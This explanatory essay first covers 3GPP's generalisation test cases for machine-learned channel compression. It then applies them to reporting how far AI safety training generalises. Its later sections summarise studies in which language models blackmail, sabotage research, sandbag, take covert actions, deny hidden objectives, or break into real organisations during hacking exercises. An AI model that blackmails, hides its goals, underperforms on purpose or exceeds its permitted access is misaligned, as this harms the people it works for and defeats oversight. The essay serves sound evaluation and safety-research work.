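Companies can replace the scenarios in this table with configurations, or change both at once. All three cases are held-out tests under 3GPP's definition of testing, but only Case 2 tests the model in a situation absent from its training. Case 3 shows whether one model can handle several familiar situations. This is useful because a phone can't store a separate model for every place. But if a company calls a good Case 3 result "generalisation", readers may think its model copes with unfamiliar places.

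Fine-tuning results are more practical because they show how much new data a company would need to adapt its model to a new place. 3GPP asks companies to report the improvement from fine-tuning along with the dataset used, including its size. An improvement that took 500 new measurements is much more useful to a network operator than the same improvement from 50,000.

Some configuration changes also alter the size of the model's input or output. For example, a model built for 32 antenna ports can't directly process a measurement from 16. The company might fill the missing entries with zeros or add a layer that converts between the two sizes, and it has to report which solution it used.

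The numbering can cause confusion because the same draft uses "Case 1" for at least five other things, including a way of monitoring a model and a way of training one. The draft sometimes uses "generalization Case 1" to avoid ambiguity. A report that refers to these cases should describe the training and test data as well as give the case number.

### What companies are to report

For most reporting items, 3GPP writes either that companies are "to report" a detail or that they are "encouraged" to report it.

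| Companies are to report | Companies are encouraged to report |
|---|---|
| The scenarios and configurations they chose for the generalisation tests | How they made one model work across several configurations |
| For Case 3, the ratio in which they mixed the datasets | The structure of the model, such as its type and number of layers |
| For fine-tuning, the size and other settings of the dataset | How they processed the data before and after the model |
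| The model's complexity, separately for the phone and the base station | The loss function, which is the quantity that training tries to reduce |
| Which version of the older codebook they compared it with | |

Complexity means the number of calculations the model needs and its size in memory or parameters. It belongs with the scores because a larger model can often get a better result by using more battery power. For the phone, most companies in the study used a network with 1 to 13 million parameters.

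The division between the two columns is not entirely consistent. Companies are only encouraged to describe the structure of an ordinary pair of networks, but they are to report it when one company trains the phone's network and another trains the base station's. The draft's general part recommends that every company describe its model and training method so that others can cross-check the results.

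None of these items is binding, because they appear in a technical report, where 3GPP's drafting rules don't allow "shall", the word that marks a requirement. Companies were also free to choose their own scenarios, so a company could make its Case 2 results look better by picking similar scenarios for A and B. It would have to name them, though, and other companies' engineers would know how similar they were.

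Results can depend heavily on whether training includes rounding. The network in the phone produces ordinary numbers, which the phone has to round to send them as a few bits. Six sources trained their networks without rounding and added a simple form of it afterwards, and their results were 2.4% to 43.2% worse than the older codebook's. Five sources included a fixed version of the same rounding in training and found gains of 3.9% to 8.64%. A reader who didn't know which method a company had used could easily draw the wrong conclusion about whether machine learning helps.

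In another experiment, companies paired one phone-side neural network with several separately trained base-station networks. Compared with a pair trained together, six sources lost at most 1.6% of performance, three lost between 1.9% and 6.64%, and five lost between 37.9% and 87%. 3GPP suggests that the companies with small losses may have used special handling, such as an extra layer in the phone's network to match it to different base stations. 3GPP only encourages companies to report how they make a model work across configurations, but a similar detail could explain nearly all of the difference between the small and large losses here.

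### The baseline tables and the spreadsheets

Companies can't compare their simulations if one imagines a quiet village and another a crowded city. 3GPP therefore gives them tables of baseline assumptions for the simulated network. These are some of the entries:

| Setting | Baseline | Freedom to depart from it |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Dense city with large outdoor base stations | Other scenarios allowed |
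| Distance between base stations | 200 m | None mentioned |
| Carrier frequency | 2 GHz | 4 GHz optional |
| Antenna ports at the base station | 32 or 16 | Others allowed; companies report their choice |
| Phones | 80% indoors at 3 km/h, 20% outdoors at 30 km/h | None mentioned |
| Network load | 20%, 50% and 70% | None mentioned |
| Phone's estimate of the channel | Realistic, with errors | Perfect estimates optional, for calibration and intermediate results |
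| Older method for comparison | Codebook from Release 16 or Release 17 | Companies report their choice; a simpler codebook allowed if it does better |

The entry on the phone's estimate of the channel prevents a common kind of inflated result, in which a model does better than any real phone could because it starts from a perfect measurement. Companies may use perfect measurements to check that their simulators agree, but 3GPP wants the final comparisons to use realistic ones.

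For the basic compression results, 3GPP also recommends a common set of choices for the model, such as comparing it with the Release 16 codebook, including rounding in training, and scoring it by SGCS. Companies can submit results for other choices too, so each can show the design it prefers while readers can still compare all companies on the common choices. According to a note under the baseline table, conclusions about the use cases should rest on generalisation tests, potentially over several scenarios, as well as on the baseline.

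Companies' results go into seven spreadsheets attached to the report. Five cover compression: basic results, generalisation across scenarios, changes of input or output size, joint training by several companies, and separate training. The other two cover predicting how the channel will change, one for basic results and one for generalisation. Because generalisation has its own spreadsheets, a reader can see that a company's basic score comes from a model tested on familiar conditions, and knows where to find the generalisation results.

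### How much the learned method gained

In the simplest setting, the base station sends a single stream of data to each phone. 3GPP summarises the improvement in SGCS over the Release 16 codebook as follows:

| Size of the compressed measurement | Sources in the main range | Main range of gains | Results listed apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 14 | 2.6% to 8.8% | 0%; 10.2% to 11.6% |
| Medium | 18 | 0.9% to 8.1% | 0.9% |
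| Large | 16 | 0.9% to 7% | −0.3% |

Nearly every company found an improvement. Because the companies compete and used different models, this is fairly strong evidence that the method works in familiar conditions. At the medium size, the largest reported improvement was nine times the smallest. Some of that range must come from differences between the models, but differences in the simulated data and amount of training would also produce a range.

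Listing unusual results separately stops one extreme figure from stretching the range while still reporting it. But deciding which results were unusual seems to have involved some judgement, since at the medium size the result listed separately is 0.9%, which is also the bottom of the main range.

A better reconstruction also increases users' data speeds by less than these percentages suggest. With a single stream and a load of up to 39%, seven sources found that phones received data only 0.2% to 2% faster on average. At loads of 70% or more, nine sources found gains of 0.23% to 9%, and some of the results listed separately reached 21.5%. Aiming the signal accurately matters more when many phones share the network. A company that reported only SGCS, or only the speed under heavy load, would give an incomplete picture of the benefit.

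### What happened in unfamiliar scenarios

To measure the loss in Case 2, 3GPP compares two models in the same test scenario B, one trained on A and the other trained on B. The test is equally difficult for both, so the difference in their scores shows how much performance the first model loses by being trained on A instead of B. If one model were tested in both scenarios instead, its score might be lower in B simply because B is harder for every model.

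The table gives results for city areas with antennas above the rooftops, streets with antennas below rooftop level, and indoor spaces such as offices. All figures are losses in SGCS compared with a model trained in the test scenario.

| Trained on | Tested on | Sources with a small loss or a gain | Sources with a larger loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street | Rooftop | 9 (loss under 1.6%) | 10 (1.69% to 21.1%) |
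| Rooftop | Street | 10 (loss under 1.5%) | 9 (1.7% to 8.1%) |
| Rooftop | Indoor | 2 (loss under 0.6%) | 3 (1.74% to 31.6%) |
| Street | Indoor | None listed | 1 (1.44% to 2.41%); 2 (27.8% to 32.86%) |
| Indoor | Rooftop | None listed | 5 (5.55% to 27.7%) |
| Indoor | Street | None listed | 3 (8.63% to 20%) |

In every company's results, models trained indoors performed much worse outdoors, so a reader can be fairly confident of that finding. The companies split almost evenly on whether models generalised between street and rooftop antennas. 3GPP concludes that a model may generalise for certain combinations of scenarios but not for others. For the street and rooftop pair, the results support a slightly different conclusion, that only some companies' models or data generalised, and a reader can't tell why from the ranges alone.

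Training on several kinds of place removed most of the loss. In Case 3, fifteen sources found that a model trained this way did between 4% worse and somewhat better than one trained only on the test scenario, with exceptions of up to 6.7%. All fifteen reported some small losses, eight reported some moderate losses and ten reported some gains. These counts overlap because a source could submit several results, which makes them hard to interpret precisely.

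The other comparisons show that it is hard to guess which changes will matter:

- **Carrier frequency.** Moving from 2 GHz to 3.5 or 4 GHz cost five sources less than 1.06%, although two sources found losses of up to 6.6% in the frequency tests.
- **Where the phones are.** Seven sources trained on phones indoors and tested on phones outdoors, losing less than 1.11%. In the opposite direction, seven sources lost between 1.9% and 11.5%.
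- **Arrangement of the antenna ports.** Two sources kept 32 ports but changed their layout, for example from two rows to four. The loss was 7% to 36.1%. With mixed training, it was at most 4.4%.
- **Size of the compressed measurement.** Two sources lost between 5.3% and 14.7%. Mixed training reduced this to at most 5.9% for most sources, and fine-tuning on the new size reduced it to at most 2.2% for the two that tried it.

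Nearly doubling the frequency did little harm, but rearranging the same number of antenna ports could lower the score by a third. A company that tested only new frequencies could truthfully report several Case 2 successes and still sell a model that failed with a different antenna. The list of scenarios and configurations the company chose is therefore at least as informative as the case number.

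The draft also applies its labels inconsistently. It counts a loss of 1.69% as moderate when the kind of place changes, but a loss of 2% as minor when the antennas change. Companies apparently grouped the results after seeing them. Agreeing on the boundaries beforehand would have made statements such as "fourteen sources observe that generalised performance can be achieved" easier to compare across tests.

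Companies also used the cases to examine a way of monitoring a deployed model. A phone doesn't have the base station's reconstruction, so it may estimate the similarity by running a substitute for the base station's neural network. If the estimate falls too low, the network can return to the older codebook. 3GPP counts an estimate as correct if it is within a set distance of the true similarity, and the strictest limit is 0.02. At that limit, two sources found that the monitor's accuracy was 1.77% to 37.42% lower if the substitute had trained on a different scenario. An unfamiliar scenario can therefore impair both the model and its monitor.

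### A worked example with CsiNet

Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AI/ML for mobile networks*, ran similar tests on four published compression models. They simulated an outdoor scene with two streets and an intersection, and a conference room of 10 by 11 metres. They reported, in decibels, the *normalised mean squared error*, which is the squared error of the reconstruction as a share of the squared size of the true channel. A value of $d$ decibels means an error share of $10^{d/10}$, so a drop of 10 decibels cuts the error share to a tenth.

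These are the outdoor results for the model CsiNet when it compresses the measurement to a quarter of its size:

| Training | Label in Gao and colleagues | Error in decibels | Error share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoors | Outdoor Case 1 | −20.0 | 1.0% |
| Indoors | Indoor Case 2 | −8.8 | 13.2% |
| Indoors, then fine-tuned outdoors | Indoor Case 3 | −20.8 | 0.8% |

The model trained indoors has

$$10^{(-8.8+20.0)/10} = 10^{1.12} \approx 13$$

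times as much error outdoors as the model trained there. Fine-tuning removes the whole gap and a little more.

Gao and colleagues use labels that can mislead a reader who knows the 3GPP draft. They call fine-tuning "Case 3" and mixed training "Case 4", but in the draft Case 3 is mixed training and fine-tuning has no number. They also name each column after the place where the model first trained, so "Indoor Case 1" is an indoor test, but "Indoor Case 2" and "Indoor Case 3" are outdoor tests. A fair comparison has to keep the test scenario fixed, as 3GPP does, so it has to combine columns with different names.

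With the test scenario held fixed, the fine-tuned model beats the one trained only on that scenario in 22 of 24 comparisons, with one tie and one narrow loss. Comparing columns with the same name can reverse this result because the columns come from different tests. Across the four models and three compression ratios, Indoor Case 3 has a larger error than Indoor Case 1 in ten of twelve comparisons, which makes fine-tuning appear harmful.

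Gao and colleagues conclude that training on one scenario and fine-tuning on another works better than training on the second alone. Their figures support this, but the paper does not give the size of the fine-tuning dataset, which 3GPP asks companies to report. If they fine-tuned on all the outdoor training data, the fine-tuned model was simply trained on more data in total than the model trained only on outdoor data. The result is much more impressive if they used a small part of it.

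The scenarios also differ in frequency (3.5 GHz outdoors, 2.4 GHz indoors) and number of samples (83,775 outdoors, 20,691 indoors). Both datasets were split 4:1, so the model trained indoors had about a quarter as much training data. This probably doesn't explain most of its error outdoors, because CsiNet trained on the larger outdoor dataset also does poorly indoors, with about ten times as much error as the model trained there. The difference in frequency may also have contributed, though the companies' results in the 3GPP study suggest that its effect is usually small.

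A ratio such as 13 can mislead if it appears without the errors behind it. When CsiNet compresses the measurement to a sixteenth of its size, its outdoor error is −10.5 decibels (about 9%) after outdoor training and −8.9 decibels (about 13%) after indoor training, a ratio of only 1.4. The ratio fell because the model trained outdoors got much worse, up from an error of about 1%, while the error after indoor training barely changed. On its own, the lower ratio would suggest that this version generalises far better. Companies should therefore report both errors along with the ratio.

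### No common dataset or baseline model

As Gao and colleagues point out, 3GPP provided no standard dataset for any of its use cases and recommended no baseline model. The scope of the 3GPP study had included considering agreed base models for calibration. Instead of supplying data, 3GPP encouraged companies to start from the same settings when they generated their own. Public datasets would not have easily filled the gap, because some contain no outdoor data, some cover a single bandwidth, and DeepMIMO, which Gao and colleagues used, does not show how a channel changes over time.

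The pooled results don't show why losses differ between companies. When two companies report losses of about 30% in moving from street to indoor data and a third reports about 2%, the third may have a better model, or its two simulated scenarios may be more alike. Readers could have separated these explanations if every company had also run the same simple reference model on its own data. A similar loss for the reference model at all three companies would suggest that the difference came from the companies' own models, and a much smaller loss at the third would suggest that it came from the data.

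The lack of a common dataset kept companies from tuning their models to one set of test data. Because they ran so many separate simulations, a finding that held across them is less likely to depend on the quirks of any one. Both the gains over the codebook in familiar scenarios and the large losses for models trained indoors held in this way. However, the spreadsheets only describe the differences in conditions and don't remove them, which limits precise comparisons between companies.

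### What 3GPP did with the results

3GPP sent compression back for more study in Release 19 rather than putting it straight into the specifications, with instructions to find a better balance between performance and complexity and to resolve the problems of training across companies. The small gains in speed and the losses of up to 87% between separately trained networks help explain both instructions. 3GPP's *38.300 v19.3.0*, an overview of the 5G radio system, lists beam management, channel prediction and positioning as the features that machine learning supports in Release 19.

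Companies were still submitting compression designs to 3GPP in 2026, as part of Release 20. In one submission, Ericsson compared two ways of choosing the number of data streams. The second was 5% faster than the first at a network load of 20%, but 7% slower at 50% and 6% slower at 70%. Because the baseline table has entries for several loads, other companies could see that neither was better at every load.

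Meanwhile, the working group responsible for performance requirements was studying testing, which would eventually require conformance tests with a pass mark. 3GPP's *Proposed update for TR 38.843 with RAN4 part* (2025) contains the group's contribution to TR 38.843 and was submitted jointly by 21 companies and other bodies, including Apple, Huawei, Samsung and the Korea Testing Laboratory. Montojo had expected the study's findings to apply to later generations of mobile networks, and 3GPP has since begun its studies for 6G.

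## Stating how far a safety result generalises

3GPP's cases can be applied to safety claims by replacing streets and offices with scenario families. The writer lists the trained and tested families, classifies each test by how the trained and tested families relate, and reports a separate result for each class.

| Class | Safety training | Test | Nearest 3GPP case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family, new items | One family | Unseen items from that family | Case 1 |
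| Different family | One or more families | A family absent from the training | Case 2 |
| Member of a training mix | Several families | Unseen items from one of them | Case 3 |
| After further training | Any of the above, followed by other training | Any of the above | None, though fine-tuning is similar |

Developers usually train on many kinds of situation at once, so most tests on families seen in training belong in the mix class. For these tests, the report should give the tested family's share of the mix, because a family that supplied half the training data is a much easier test than one that supplied 1%. Pure same-family tests mostly come from experiments in which researchers train a copy of a model on a single dataset.

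An AI developer often follows safety training with further training for another purpose, such as coding, and readers need to know whether the model still behaves safely afterwards. Such training differs in purpose from 3GPP's fine-tuning, which adapts a model to the test scenario.

Every class also needs a failure rate for the model without the safety training, measured on the same test. Suppose a model fails in 2% of runs in familiar families and 6% in unfamiliar ones. The training seems to have worked less well in the unfamiliar families, but they may simply be harder. If $f_0$ is the failure rate without the training and $f_1$ the rate with it, the share of failures removed is

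$$g = \frac{f_0 - f_1}{f_0}.$$

If the failure rates without training were 4% and 30%, the training removed half the failures in the familiar families and four-fifths of those in the unfamiliar ones.

### The same score in two classes

Anthropic's blackmail results show why a report should state how closely a test resembles the model's training data. According to Kutasov and colleagues, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the test, while Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in up to 96% of runs. But Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, and no other released models, on scenarios built like the test. Opus 4.5's perfect score is therefore much better evidence that good behaviour generalises than Haiku 4.5's is.

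Kutasov and colleagues also chose models whose pretraining ended before Anthropic publicly described the blackmail scenario, so that their pretraining data could not include accounts of it.

### Tests outside the trained families

Kutasov and colleagues found that training on scenarios like the tests did not improve results on a separate audit. They also tried much less similar material, consisting of documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave) and stories about AIs behaving well. None of this material targeted blackmail, yet the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, a reduction of about 71% on a type of test absent from the training.

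A writer who lists the trained families should also say how the developer produced the responses, because a family's name is little indication of the quality of its examples. In the dataset where users ask for ethical advice, Claude reviewed and rewrote each response to fit the constitution. When the researchers skipped that step, the trained model misbehaved in 19% of test runs instead of about 1%, yet both versions of the dataset would have the same entry in the list.

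OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, is a useful example for reporting because it groups its tests by how far they are from the training. Midtraining comes between general pretraining and the later stages that teach a model to reason and follow instructions. OpenAI made three versions of a model about the size of its o4-mini. It trained one on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose well, another on the same number about AIs that choose badly, and the third on neither. All three then had the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

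| Distance from the documents | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Near | Multiple-choice questions about similar fictional AIs | The version trained on good examples did best and the one trained on bad examples did worst |
| Further | Seven chat tests, including deception and blackmail | The two document-trained versions scored about the same on five of the seven |
| Furthest | Tasks with tools and impossible coding problems | No significant difference among the three, on average |

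A report with only the multiple-choice results would have made the method look successful. The furthest group included some of the tests for covert action from Apollo Research and OpenAI's 2025 study of training against scheming. Covert actions include secretly breaking rules and underperforming on purpose.

Results from OpenAI and from Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic seem to conflict on whether training on documents generalises. The amount of text does not explain the difference, because OpenAI used about 340 million tokens, while Kutasov and colleagues saw a significant improvement from 14 million tokens of stories. However, the Anthropic stories often narrated a character's reasons and state of mind, while OpenAI used an existing set of scenarios about AI misconduct and its avoidance. OpenAI also left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents. Neither set of results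 therefore supports a claim as broad as "training on documents about good AI behaviour generalises".

### When test scores steer the training

Choosing a training method by its test scores also makes the test less independent of the training. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tracked this unusually carefully in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents invent and test training methods for ten problems, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). For each problem, the agents tried to raise scores on three to five benchmarks. The agents knew the benchmarks' names and their own scores but could not see the test items.

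Each problem also had a benchmark that the agents never knew about. On all ten hidden benchmarks, the top method in the agents' ranking beat the untrained model. Chen and colleagues then used the hidden scores to choose which of the leading methods to test further. From then on, they treated the hidden benchmark as part of the selection and used Petri for their final test. Petri is an automated audit in which another AI system holds long conversations with the model. The chosen methods beat the untrained model on Petri for almost every problem and conversation length.

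Anthropic reports in its summary that the agents closed 85% of the safety gap for deception, compared with 20% for human researchers. The 85% figure comes from the benchmarks that guided the search, so it is a result on familiar tests. The human researchers also could not revise their ideas after seeing a score. The Petri results are a better basis for a claim about new situations. The improvement did not generalise when the agents worked on only one benchmark, which is a good reason to state how many benchmarks guided the training.

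Chen and colleagues combine a problem's benchmark results using a geometric mean, which multiplies the $n$ results and takes the $n$th root. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average is 60% but the geometric mean is zero. A writer who needs a single figure for several families could use the geometric mean to avoid hiding a family in which the training failed.

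### From admitting errors to admitting hidden goals

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, tested generalisation between very different task families. They trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations built from 385 school-level questions. In each, the assistant gave a right or wrong answer, the user asked whether it was true, and the assistant replied honestly. They then gave the model four long tasks, each with a second objective that it was told to keep confidential. In one, the model had to plan a day trip while sharing the user's location with an outside email address.

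When asked directly afterwards, the original model always denied having a hidden objective. The trained model nearly always admitted it and falsely confessed in at most 1% of the runs that had no hidden objective. Its F1 score, which combines the share of hidden objectives detected with the share of confessions that were true, was 0.98 out of 1.

Li and colleagues support their claim of generalisation by listing how the training differed from the tests. The training had no hidden objectives, no instructions to conceal anything and only two turns of conversation, while the test tasks ran for 20 to 150 turns. They also report that the effect was weakest on questions about whether the model had done harm. Some of the objectives, such as booking needlessly expensive flights, were not obviously harmful, and they suspect that earlier training made the model reluctant to call itself unsafe.

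Any claim based on this experiment should state two limits. The training improved the model's admissions of its secret objectives, but the model still carried them out about as often as before. The researchers also supplied every objective in the instructions, and a model might be less able or willing to report a goal it had picked up in training.

### Tests after further training

Earlier research on chat models found that further training, even on harmless data, can undo safety training. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, found much more persistence in tasks with simulated tools, such as freeing disk space without deleting important files. He trained four openly available models for safety and then for helpfulness, and measured

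$$\text{persistence} = \frac{S_{\text{both}} - S_{\text{help}}}{S_{\text{safe}} - S_{\text{help}}},$$

where $S_{\text{safe}}$ is the safety score after safety training alone, $S_{\text{help}}$ the score after helpfulness training alone, and $S_{\text{both}}$ the score after safety training followed by helpfulness training. With invented scores of 2.4, 1.4 and 2.24 out of 3, persistence would be 0.84/1.00, or 84%, which is the figure Plaut found overall.

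Three times, Plaut split 144 tasks at random into 72 for training and 72 for testing. Two AI graders scored the tasks, and each model trained on one grader's scores was tested with the other, so it could not succeed just by learning one grader's habits. But all the tasks came from one benchmark, and both rounds of training used the same 72. The 84% therefore applies to new tasks from that benchmark after a fairly narrow kind of further training.

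Other experiments used different further training and got different results. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of the constitution documents survived reinforcement learning, but this training was itself aimed at harmlessness. OpenAI found that reasoning training tended to erase the harm done by documents about badly behaved AIs. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their improvements would survive extensive training on other tasks. "The behaviour persisted through further training" is therefore too vague for a report. The writer has to say what the further training taught, how much there was, and which families the developer tested again afterwards.

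### The trouble with "different"

The main objection to using 3GPP's cases for language models is that nobody has agreed what makes two scenarios different. Radio scenarios differ in quantities an engineer can list, such as carrier frequency and antenna layout, whereas a language model's scenarios differ in subject, length, tools, temptation, tone and many other ways, any of which might matter.

Changing only the AI's name in a scenario can affect a model's behaviour, though few people would call the renamed scenario a new family. Kutasov and colleagues made this change in a test where the model could sabotage cancer research, and Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the name was not Claude. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, by contrast, safe behaviour carried over to versions of the task with different names.

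A test can differ from training in the software around the model as well as in the situation. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes generalisation to new software from generalisation to new situations, and cites an experiment in which standard training with human feedback made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in tasks where it acted as an agent. A test that poses the same ethical dilemma as the training can therefore still be far from it if the software differs.

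If the boundaries between scenario families are loose, a developer can overstate how far its safety training generalises. For example, it could count "blackmailing an engineer" and "blackmailing a manager" as two families, train on one, test on the other and claim that the training works in a new family. Readers can catch this only if the report describes both families in enough detail to compare them.

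Pretraining raises a further difficulty, because a family that is absent from the safety training may be common in pretraining data such as novels, news stories and forum posts. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) asks how to define a shift between training and test data when the model may already have met similar material in pretraining. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained a small model from scratch on simple stories without spelling mistakes, so that they could be confident that typos were new to it.

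Uncontrolled pretraining data is a serious problem for a claim that a model has never met anything like the test, but it matters less for a claim about the effect of safety training. The rate without safety training already reflects what the model learned in pretraining, so comparing the rates with and without safety training on the same test isolates what the safety training added. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, recommend much the same approach when pretraining data can't be controlled, and note that few studies follow it.

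### Labelling the difference with GenBench

Hupkes and colleagues reviewed 449 papers on generalisation in language processing and classified 619 experiments along five axes. Their taxonomy, known as GenBench, comes with a small card on which researchers mark where each experiment belongs. Here is how a card might look for Kutasov and colleagues' experiment with advice to users:

| Axis | What it records | Possible entry |
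|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Why anyone wants to know | Practical: whether safety training carries over to use as an agent |
| Type of generalisation | What the model has to carry over, such as a skill to a new task, language or subject | Across tasks, from giving advice to acting |
| Type of shift | What changes between the two sets of data | Covariate or full |
| Source of the shift | Whether the data is natural, split on purpose or generated | Fully generated |
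| Locus of the shift | The stages of training and testing between which the change occurs | Between fine-tuning data and test data |

The type of shift has a mathematical definition. If $x$ is the input and $y$ the right output, the data follows

$$p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x).$$

A *covariate shift* changes the inputs but not the right response to each one, a *label shift* changes the right responses but not the inputs, and a *full shift* changes both. Safety reports seldom mention label shifts, although they can turn good behaviour into bad. For example, a model trained never to open a colleague's email would be wrong to refuse when a customer uses it to sort a shared inbox with everyone's permission.

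GenBench also has a label, *assumed shift*, for studies in which researchers assume, without checking, that the test data differs from the training data. They may have had no access to the training data, or they may have had access but not analysed it thoroughly. Outside testers of commercial models will often have to use this label, and a developer that has not compared its test data with its training data should use it too.

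The labels make claims easier to sort but do not measure how far apart two families are. People can also disagree about which label applies. One entry is "covariate or full" because the choice depends on whether advising a person and acting alone count as the same task.

### Measuring distance

One way to measure how far a test is from training is to compare the data. *OODBench* (2026) measures how much of a set of unusual images, used to test models that process pictures and text, overlaps in meaning with open models' training data. It concludes, with 95% confidence, that at least 90% of open models have an overlap of 5% or less. Outsiders can't search closed models' training data, so the argument for those models has to build on this result. A developer could run the same check on its own safety training data, but a low overlap would show only that the data contained few close matches to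 the test, not how different the rest was.

Researchers can also compare what happens inside the model. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, studied how training on one value, such as honesty, affects a model's behaviour on others:

1. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution and trained separate copies of four open models, each copy on a single value.
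2. They tested the copies on 11,188 scenarios in which two values conflict, and calculated how much of the remaining gap on each value the training had closed.
3. They represented each value in several ways, including its written description and the model's internal activity when it produced responses for and against the value.
4. They checked whether values with similar representations also had more effect on each other in training.

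Similarity between the written descriptions predicted almost nothing, with a rank correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical rankings. The best methods based on internal activity reached 0.45. The highest correlation a similarity score could reach was about 0.89, because the score is the same in both directions, while training on value A may affect B more than training on B affects A.

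These results are evidence against judging the distance between scenario families by their names, although Liu and colleagues studied values rather than scenarios and used models of at most 32 billion parameters. A correlation of 0.45 is far too weak to replace a test, but it could help a developer choose which untested family to try next. Text was a better predictor when the researchers used example responses instead of descriptions, so a report that prints a sample item from each family may tell readers more than one that only names the families.

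Suresh and colleagues measure how unfamiliar a single input is to a model. They use a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rebuilds the model's internal activity from a small number of features, many of which people can interpret. Their score for an input is

$$F(x) = \frac{\lVert x - Dz \rVert^2}{s} + \sum_i z_i \log\frac{1 - p_i}{p_i}.$$

Here $x$ is the model's internal activity, $Dz$ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and $s$ is the typical reconstruction error. The strength of feature $i$ is $z_i$, and $p_i$ is how often it appeared in the autoencoder's training. The score rises when the reconstruction is poor or when rare features become active. In the small model trained on clean stories, putting a typo in every word activated nearly 30% more features. In a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, typos in 5% of words lowered accuracy on the knowledge test MMLU from 66.7% to 51.0%.

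The method also flagged successful jailbreaks as unusual. But its score measures distance from the text used to train the autoencoder, which for Llama was a large collection of chats. A scenario could resemble that text and still be unlike anything in the safety training. Developers who want to support a generalisation claim would have to adapt the score to their safety data, and outsiders could not check the score without access to the model's internals.

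### Tests written after training

It is easier to check that test material is newer than the training data than to measure how much the two differ. Researchers can build tests from material newer than a model's data cut-off, although *LUNA* (2023) warns that such tests soon go out of date as new models appear. The same approach works for whole families of scenarios. If an outside laboratory writes a family after training has ended and keeps it private until the test, the developer cannot have trained for it or used its score to choose a method. The developer should still search its training for similar environments after the test and report what it finds.

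Real incidents are another source of new families. After Claude models broke into real organisations during hacking exercises, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a faulty hacking exercise with no permitted solution. For models trained before the incidents, this exercise tests an unanticipated situation. Once a developer trains a model on similar exercises, it moves to the mix class, and results from before and after that change are no longer comparable.

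### A complete disclosure for an invented model

In this invented example, Developer C trains a model to admit its mistakes. Half the training examples are about wrong factual answers, 30% are about bugs in the model's own code, and 20% are about errors in spreadsheets. None involves tools or more than four turns of conversation. Developer C then trains the model on programming tasks for three weeks before releasing it.

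In each test, a user asks the model whether its earlier work is correct. In half the tests, the testers have planted a mistake in the record of that work. The other half have no mistake, because otherwise a model that always confessed would get a perfect score. Each row covers 400 different scenarios with a mistake and 400 without, run once each, so the 95% margin of error on any figure is at most about 5 points. "Without" refers to the same version of the model with the admission training left out.

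| Version | Tested family | Class | Admits mistake: without | Admits mistake: with | False admissions: with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial copy, trained on factual answers only | Factual answers | Same family, new items | 40% | 97% | 1% |
| Trial copy, trained on factual answers only | Bugs in code | Different family | 35% | 58% | 3% |
| Full training mix | Factual answers | Member of the mix (50%) | 40% | 96% | 2% |
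| Full training mix | Bugs in code | Member of the mix (30%) | 35% | 93% | 3% |
| Full training mix | Spreadsheet errors | Member of the mix (20%) | 38% | 91% | 3% |
| Full training mix | Files deleted by mistake, with tools, about 30 turns | Different family | 20% | 72% | 4% |
| Full training mix | Ignored instructions in office work, with tools, about 50 turns | Different family, written by an outside laboratory after all training ended | 20% | 50% | 6% |
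| Released model | Factual answers | Member of the mix, after further training | 41% | 95% | 2% |
| Released model | Files deleted by mistake | Different family, after further training | 24% | 60% | 5% |
| Released model | Ignored instructions | Different family, written by an outside laboratory, after further training | 21% | 41% | 6% |

The trial copy shows how much the model depends on training in a particular family. Trained on factual answers alone, it admitted 58% of coding bugs, while the version also trained on bugs admitted 93%. By Plaut's measure, persistence through the programming training was $(95-41)/(96-41)$, or 98%, for factual answers, but only $(60-24)/(72-24)$, or 75%, for deleted files. A developer that retested only factual answers would have missed most of the loss.

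The strongest claim Developer C can make from this table is:

> We trained the released model to admit mistakes in factual answers when a user asks directly, and it does so in 95% of tests with a planted mistake. The training did not cover deleted files or ignored instructions. In those tests, the model admits the planted mistake 60% and 41% of the time, compared with 24% and 21% without the training. In 2% to 6% of tests, it admits a mistake it did not make.

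The table does not support this claim:

> The model admits its mistakes more than 90% of the time, even in situations it has never seen.

Developer C could cite four rows in which a version trained on factual answers or the full mix admitted more than 90% of its mistakes on unseen items, and a fifth row for the released model. But all those items came from families used in training. In families not used in training, the released model hid or denied 40% of its mistakes with deleted files and 59% of those with ignored instructions. Developer C also could not claim that the model makes fewer mistakes or reports them without being asked, because the testers planted every mistake and a user always asked about it.

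## How telecommunications bodies turn reports into tests with a pass mark

Developer C's table depends on the developer honestly reporting what its model was trained on, which a customer can't check. Telecommunications standards bodies avoid much of this problem by setting the same test conditions and required results for every product, so they don't need to know how each one was built. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, used this approach to decide which radio technologies count as 5G. 3GPP is now adapting it to phones with learned components.

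### How ITU judged candidates for 5G

ITU calls 5G "IMT-2020". The rules for candidates are in ITU's *Requirements, evaluation criteria and submission templates for the development of IMT-2020* (2017), or Report M.2411. The test methods are in ITU's *Guidelines for evaluation of radio interface technologies for IMT-2020* (2017), or Report M.2412. A candidate has to meet every requirement in five test environments, each with set parameters. These are some of the required figures:

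| Test environment | Intended use | Example of a required figure |
|---|---|---|
| Indoor hotspot | Fast mobile internet | 10 Mbit/s of download capacity per square metre |
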